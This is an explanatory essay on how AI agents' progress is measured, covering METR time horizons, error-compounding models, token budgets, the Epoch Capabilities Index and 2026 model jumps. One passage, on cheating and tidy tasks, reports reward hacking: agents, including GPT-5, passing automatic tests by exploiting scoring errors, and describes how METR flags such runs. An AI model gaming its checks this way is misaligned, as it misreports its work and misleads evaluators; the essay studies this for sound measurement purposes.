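| 0 | 96% | 17 | 0.03% |
| 7 | 98% | 34 | 2% |
| 14 | 99% | 69 | 13% |
| 21 | 99.5% | 138 | 37% |
| 28 | 99.75% | 277 | 61% |

A firm that tested agents only on the 200-step job would see almost no progress for seven months, then a rise from 2% to 61% over the next 21 months. That rise is steep, but a sudden one would require several halvings of the error rate in a single release. A test of single steps would make progress seem to be running out, because the last improvement in the table is only a quarter of a point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument against judging progress by short tests.

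Toby Ord applied the same idea to real tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the 170 tasks behind METR's time horizon, the task length, in skilled human working time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, with the minutes measured by how long a human would need. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

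0.5^(t / T)

where T is the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that finishes a day's work half the time will finish two days' work a quarter of the time.

Under this rule, an agent reaches 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life (its 50% horizon), and 99% success on tasks about one seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes. If horizons double every seven months, agents reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after they reach 50%, and each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes about two more years.

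### Do errors really strike independently?

The half-life rule assumes that an agent is as likely to fail late in a task as early, and that it never recovers from a serious mistake. Humans did not fit the rule well. About half succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, which under the rule implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the actual rate was over 20%. They may have been better at fixing mistakes, though Ord pointed out that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

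Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible formula to METR's data:

chance of success = exp(−(t / s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate was probably not constant.

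This greatly changes the estimates for reliable work. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of about half a minute if k were 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and according to Ord it gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. None of these 99% figures deserves much trust.

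Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that we can't tell from the curves whether the failure rate falls during a task. For example, an agent might have a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and four hours on the rest, with a constant failure rate within every task. Its successes on long tasks would come almost entirely from the easier group, so the combined curve would flatten as if the agent had become more reliable.

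Repeated runs give more information about whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If the rate rises, the two short successes are more likely, because neither run reaches the riskier second hour. In METR's records of individual runs, Zhao found no clear case of a falling rate, and the results for all five leading models in the older dataset suggested a rising one. The newer dataset is less clear, and the result disappeared for tasks whose human times came from people actually doing them. Longer tasks may also be harder per minute, which would produce the same pattern in these data.

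Sinha and colleagues got around that problem by making one simple task longer. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet within 15 turns, the best of these in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct, which means its average reliability per turn had dropped to about 95% or lower.

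The researchers then rewrote the models' past answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The models made more new errors at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Larger models performed much better with a long, correct history, but their size did not prevent a history full of mistakes from hurting their accuracy. These models' errors are therefore not independent, so the simple formula overestimates their performance.

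Reasoning models behaved differently. Qwen3 models that worked through each turn in writing were no less accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four when it had to answer directly, but its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100.

| Model (2025) | Additions in one turn at 80% accuracy | Reliability per step implied by the formula |
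|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's fivefold lead over Claude 4 Sonnet corresponds to a difference of 0.04 points per step. Adding numbers is much simpler than office work, where an agent may have several good ways to proceed and a chance to go back.

Correcting mistakes can matter as much as making fewer of them. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps. If it can't correct any errors, it has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it learns to notice and undo 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task, even though it errs as often as before. Training a model to check its work could therefore produce a real jump in performance on long tasks.

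Some recent results may fit this explanation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, up from 1.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Anthropic says Opus 5 checks its work more reliably and wastes less effort on dead ends. No published experiment separates the effect of error repair from that of the other changes in these models, so error repair is only a plausible cause.

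### Better results from the same model

An agent can also perform better when its user lets it work for longer. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares results for the same models under different limits on tokens per task. Agents needed a limit of 10 million tokens or more to solve about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

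Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon at 80% success on the narrow tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months under the lower limit. At that rate, new models would take about 13 months to produce the same increase. The higher limit also made the trend across recent models about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from extra tokens. Part of what looks like a sudden gain may therefore be ability that earlier tests missed because their token limits were too low.

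Extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. METR suggested in July 2026 that as spending rises, agents' scores flatten sooner than humans' do on most tasks.

Better scaffolds seem to add less. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own general-purpose scaffolds, one of which is little more than a loop of acting and reading the result. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of random resamples of the data. With GPT-5, Codex had the longer horizon in 14.5%. However, both products are designed for people who check in and give directions, and METR's tasks involve no human. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its result, unlike in AISI's tests, perhaps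 because METR's tasks were different and its model was older.

A technique may also work only with a good enough model. Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to write out its steps beat ordinary prompting only for models trained with more than about 10^23 operations. Similarly, AutoGPT's loop was of little use with GPT-4, though later models work well in much the same loop. Once a suitable model exists, someone can find a better way to run it at any time.

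*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, September 2026) describes how the two researchers gave groups of ordinary coding agents a research area, papers, computing tools and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers' earlier tools had not achieved such results. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. Most of the work came from the newest models, but some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on public sale for almost two months.

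## Time horizons: measuring agents by the length of task they complete

METR designed its time horizon to put very different models on one scale. Most benchmarks give a percentage, and it is hard to say how much more an agent can do at 60% than at 50%. They also cover a narrow range of ability, so every model from 2019 scores zero on a test that suits a model from 2026. METR's published horizons range from about two seconds of human working time, for GPT-2, to a full working day.

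### From test results to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method. The paper uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies 30-fold takes eight hours. A computer scores every attempt. For tasks scored on a scale, the pass mark is based on human performance.

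The researchers then hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable human times for them.

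Each agent attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve to that agent's passes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of h and β are the ones that make the observed results most probable. Similar tasks each count for less, so that a large group of them does not dominate the result.

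Suppose an agent makes 40 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths.

| Human time | Successes out of 40 | Observed rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 36 | 90% | 90% |
| 16 minutes | 30 | 75% | 76% |
| 64 minutes | 22 | 55% | 53% |
| 256 minutes | 12 | 30% | 28% |
| 1,024 minutes | 4 | 10% | 12% |

The best fit has h at 75 minutes and β at 0.76. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives

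80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

which is about 12 minutes for this agent.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task an agent can do, not how long it can work alone, as people often assume. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. At a 50% horizon, an agent's chance of success still varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours in the first version of the measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

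Agents are compared with a skilled person who is new to the work. Kwa and colleagues found that, on some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. Agents did about as well on these jobs as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' shorter times would.

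### From minutes to hours

METR released version 1.1 of its measurements in January 2026. It had 228 tasks, and 31 of them were at least eight hours long, up from 14. The table gives results from this version.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
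| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Only the last row includes it, so the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was probably somewhat larger than it looks here. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years, or one doubling every four and a half months.

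METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using models that were at the frontier when they came out.

| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth in a year at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

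The two figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused the old horizons for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. In the second row, the trend became noticeably steeper mainly because the tasks changed. On the new tasks, the original GPT-4's horizon fell by 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The 89-day figure also comes from a short period with few models. We would need a wider set of benchmarks to tell whether progress has really sped up.

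Kwa and colleagues' study of agents' failures supports the idea that error repair matters. They read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by the reasoning model o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in two. The most common failure for o1 was giving up too early, which happened in 16 runs. The two sets are not strictly comparable, because o1 passed more tasks and so its failures came from harder ones.

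### Half the time or four times in five

An employer would rarely be happy with work that fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong user collected METR's figures for GPT-5 under version 1.0, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The gap is wider for Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours for the 50% horizon and a little over one hour for the 80% horizon.

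The 80% figure is less reliable than it appears. In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calls it something of an afterthought. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a new model does better on very long tasks and no worse on short ones, the fitted curve becomes shallower, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has improved.

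The method cannot yet measure horizons at higher levels of reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to report every model's 99% horizon as zero. This is a serious gap for anyone using horizons to judge what firms can delegate, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

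### The ceiling

METR needs tasks that an agent fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If an agent passed every task, a horizon of a month would fit the results as well as a horizon of a year. Opus 4.6 came close enough to this that the interval around its estimate ran from 5 hours to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to limit the estimate from above. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

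In a February progress report, METR (2026) described version 1.1 as nearly saturated, within weeks of its release. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take at least 16 hours, and none takes more than 30. METR now notes on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

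METR is also least certain about the length of the long tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, people had completed only 5 under timed conditions, so METR relied on estimates for the other 26.

### Few tasks in the range that matters

Even before the ceiling became a problem, a handful of tasks determined the most-discussed results. The LessWrong user shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range of the leading models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were hacking contests. shash42 suspected that Anthropic had limited the model's training in hacking for safety reasons. If so, a few cybersecurity tasks had shortened its horizon for programming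 in general.

shash42 also suspected that the logistic curve more or less guaranteed an exponential trend. A METR researcher replied in the comments that other curves give an exponential trend as well. On this account, the trend comes from two facts about the data: the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of their length, and models' average scores have risen at a steady rate.

There are about 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours, so if the tasks were spread evenly across them, each doubling of the horizon would add about six percentage points to the average score. Another commenter noted that Opus 4.5 scored about 75% and GPT-5 about 70%, and that this five-point difference corresponded to roughly twice the horizon. A chart of the scores would have looked like slow, steady progress. The score and horizon charts are both accurate, but "twice the horizon" means success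 on tasks that take people twice as long, not being twice as good a programmer.

It is harder for a better curve to answer the criticism that AI companies can train for the test. The topics of METR's tasks are public, and they are the kinds of work these companies most want to automate. Kwa accepts much of this criticism. Any task that a computer can score can also be used for training, so a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overstate ability on real work unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones companies train on.

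METR has checked for one version of the problem by removing the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, or almost five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and the model is also strong at similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

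### How much the curve and the clock matter

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry tested how sensitive the results were to other choices. In one test, he counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless ones make the fitted curve shallower. Removing them made the curve steeper, which brought the two horizons closer together.

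For recent models, the reasonable alternative ways of fitting the curve that Barry tried lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. These shifts mostly stay within METR's published intervals. The curve that best predicted results on unseen tasks used the same slope (β) for every model. Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the shape of the curve.

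In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss argued that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold because it does not model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Barry's alternatives mostly raise the 80% horizon instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also models variation in difficulty, but its success curves for the strongest AIs nearly coincide with those from a simple logistic fit. A tenfold overstatement therefore seems unlikely. Moss also found that several shapes of growth fit the past equally well, which matters most for anyone extending the trend.

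The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably include more overestimates than underestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, although Barry could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

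Counting failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up after five hours, the task probably takes longer than five hours, but METR uses only the successful times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. We would expect this if the errors are similar for short and long tasks, because multiplying every task length by the same factor changes all the horizons by that factor but doesn't change how fast they double.

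An error confined to the long tasks would change the slope of the trend. If METR has overstated the lengths of its longest tasks twofold, so that Opus 4.6's true horizon is six hours, the doubling time since GPT-4 would be about 158 days instead of 138. In a note, Kwa acknowledges that such a bias could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler raised the related possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data to test it.

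### Does human time measure difficulty for an AI?

All of this assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from which AIs passed it, then compared that with how long the task takes people. In METR's formula, difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of time, but they let it follow a flexible curve.

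The time a task takes humans predicted its difficulty for AI well, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rose with length. A 30-minute task was only slightly harder for AI than a 3-minute one, but a 5-hour task was much harder than a 30-minute one, even though both steps are tenfold. Part of the rise in time horizons during the GPT-4 era therefore reflected a smaller gain in ability than an equal rise would today. Correcting for this makes little difference for the newest models.

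Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. This supports using the chart to track relative progress, and they do not dispute its exponential trend, but it gives less support for reading the vertical axis literally as minutes and hours. They add that the roughly straight relationship may not continue for tasks longer than a day. Another flat stretch would make horizons rise sharply for a modest gain in ability, and a steep one would make progress appear to stall.

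### Cheating and tidy tasks

An agent can pass an automatic test without doing the work, for instance by exploiting an error in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. METR now uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs in every set of results, and several people review the flagged runs before changing any scores. For version 1.1, it also repaired or removed tasks that were easy to exploit. Cheating that reviewers miss makes the measured horizon too long, but counting detected cheating as failure may make it too short if the agent could have done the task honestly.

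METR's tasks are also much tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions, require no knowledge of earlier conversations and involve no other people. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is decent evidence that the trend also holds for somewhat messier work. However, even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, so they were still tidier than an ordinary job.

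Company data suggest that the remaining gap is large. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports OpenAI figures showing that, by October 2026, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research assignments without human help. Opus 4.6's curve, from eight months earlier, predicts about 70% success on a three-hour METR task. The comparison is loose because the models and the methods of estimating human time differ. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do at work. METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's full day of work, so Naam's criticism applies more to how others use the chart than to the measurements.

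### Horizons outside software

METR has applied the same method to other fields and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have had a horizon of only one to three minutes on such tasks. Kwa gives a similar example from robotics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours for software.

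In some fields, the time a task takes a person tells us little about how hard it is for AI. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, sorted its tasks by the time a skilled user needs. Of the tasks over two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those under 30 minutes. People can easily drag an object to the right place on a screen, so human time doesn't reflect how hard seeing and clicking are for agents. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. Kwa calls this unexplained, since better-paid jobs should generally take longer. Nguyen and Fithian also cite work by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, in which human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

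Quoting a single time horizon for "AI" without naming the field is therefore misleading. The best-documented figures are for software, one of the fields in which agents are strongest.

### Newer measures

METR has also tried measuring agents by money instead of time. It defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR put the human cost of a 1% speed-up at about $2,500, a very uncertain figure, and let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. Because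 the contest has no pass mark, it can still measure improvement in agents strong enough to pass every task in a fixed set.

METR updated the time-horizon chart on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities relevant to AI research as improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some abilities have continued to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at programming.

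Two of the new tasks show the difference. In one, AI models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

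## Benchmark trends: has progress sped up?

METR's chart has become steeper since 2024, but it covers mostly software and depends on few tasks. A wider set of tests should better show whether AI progress as a whole has sped up. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, though, so researchers have to link many of them to follow a longer trend.

### Many tests, one scale

School examiners have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. They use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI, treating whole benchmarks as the questions. Their formula is

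expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%.

Models tested on several benchmarks let us compare models that have no benchmark in common. If GPT-4 and o1 were both tested on an easy benchmark, and o1 and GPT-5 were both tested on a hard one, we can compare GPT-4 with GPT-5 through o1. A computer adjusts all the values of C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left release dates out of the calculation, so the steady rise they found over time comes from the scores alone.

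The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's regularly updated version of this scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope's effect by comparing two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4 points): WeirdML, in which models write machine learning code for unusual problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
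|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point gain in capability adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. A sudden rise on one benchmark may therefore mean only that its scores climb steeply with capability.

### What a point means

The benchmark scores don't determine the scale on which capability is measured. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would adding 100 to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is "15% more capable". Two rates of progress can still be compared, because changing the units would multiply both by the same factor.

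The ECI formula uses an S-shaped curve that treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a test as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95%. Nobody has shown that these are equal gains in ability. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well while making some gaps larger and others smaller. The formula also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve shape. We can be fairly confident that a model with a much higher ECI is better, but less confident that a ten-point gain in 2026 is as much progress as a ten-point gain in 2023.

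For the same reason, linear growth on the ECI is consistent with exponential growth on METR's chart. Epoch AI noted that, at the index's launch, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, steady growth in points means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals.

### Tests for a trend break

A trend break is a date at which the level or slope of a trend changes. To look for one, Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the best models' scores and estimated the date of the join from the data, which gave April 2024. On their original scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart, progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is 1.95 times as fast, just under the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration.

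Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated histories. When the speed of progress doubled and the scores were moderately noisy, the method detected the change within two or three months. But when nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Someone who gave an acceleration a 50% chance beforehand should therefore be only about 72% confident after an alarm, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

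The estimated date of the speed-up is also five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, but reasoning models could still be the cause. A trend made of two connected lines can't jump, so it has to bend before a sudden rise.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a stricter test. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Curves with more adjustable numbers usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged all eight by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the scores up to a given date and checked its forecasts for the next six months, then moved the date forward by one result and repeated the process.

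| Measure | What it covers | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Separate lines for reasoning models and others |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | Mostly software tasks | Separate lines |
| Combined maths index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Separate lines |
| WeirdML index | Machine learning code, with five attempts and no outside tools | One straight line |

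On the three measures that sped up, reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This held under four ways of choosing the data, including one that counted only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't settle whether progress moved to a new steady rate or is still accelerating.

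WeirdML may be an exception because companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three other measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so they are much weaker evidence that progress has sped up in fields such as law or management.

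### The new slope

In Epoch AI's results as of 1 September 2026, the best reasoning models had gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for the best non-reasoning models before them. At five points per doubling, 14 points a year would double the time horizon about every 130 days, almost the same as METR's figure of 131 days since 2023. The agreement is reassuring, although both measures rely on similar kinds of task.

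Epoch AI's table also shows that the break was hard to see when it happened. On 12 September 2024, the trend line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, released that day, scored 136.6, about eight months ahead of the line. But the 90% range for the next model on the old trend was about 127 to 138, so o1-mini could still have been an unusually good result on that trend. The full o1, released in December, scored 142.7, which was well over a year ahead of the line and clearly outside the range.

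The comparison depends somewhat on where the older line begins. Epoch AI starts it with GPT-4, which scores 126. A version of GPT-3.5 released three months after GPT-4 scores only 113, so GPT-4 was a large jump. The frontier then barely moved for almost a year, with Claude 3 Opus scoring 126.5 in February 2024. Starting the line just after the GPT-4 jump makes the older pace look slow. But Epoch AI's April study started with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and still found a speed-up, so the starting point can't explain all of it.

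### The Claude Mythos Preview jump

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access to a limited group of partners, mainly for cybersecurity. Anthropic had scored the model on its own version of the ECI, which uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. These scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

Anthropic's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had improved along a line rising 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview landed 5.8 points above that line:

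5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years

It therefore came about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend, only two months after Opus 4.6. Anthropic then measured the change in slope by dividing the rate of progress after a chosen break date by the rate before it. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the results for three break dates.

| Break placed at | Released | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
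|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

All three rows describe the same models. The last figure is so high mainly because it spreads the jump over only two months. An extra 5.8 points over two months adds about 35 points to the yearly rate, while the same gain over six months adds about 12. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope also depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score, which was very uncertain. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to measure the model well, and Anthropic acknowledged that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have given the model's strengths more or less weight.

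Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and scored one point above the old trend line, which is less than a month ahead and within the usual error. In late May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took Opus 4.7's result as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because of its size. If he is right, Anthropic gained several months by building a bigger model, while its models of ordinary size kept improving at the old rate. We can't tell from Opus 4.7 whether the next very large model would also be ahead of trend.

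The jump also shrinks when we compare Mythos Preview with every company's models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites an outside estimate that converts Anthropic's result to about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, but adds that this is probably slightly too high. Epoch AI's industry trend line stood at 159.5 that day, so Mythos Preview was little more than a month ahead. Opus 4.6 had been two points below the line, so part of the jump was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

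Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index has more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Mythos Preview could be well ahead of the trend on agent work and close to it on other tasks. Todd did not rule out a lasting acceleration, but thought a fluke, catching up or an unusually large training run more likely. That seems about right, since only one model is that far from the trend line.

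### GPT-6 Astra: a jump on one test

The most dramatic result of 2026 is GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how models handle unfamiliar environments. GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks earlier, had scored 7.8%. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

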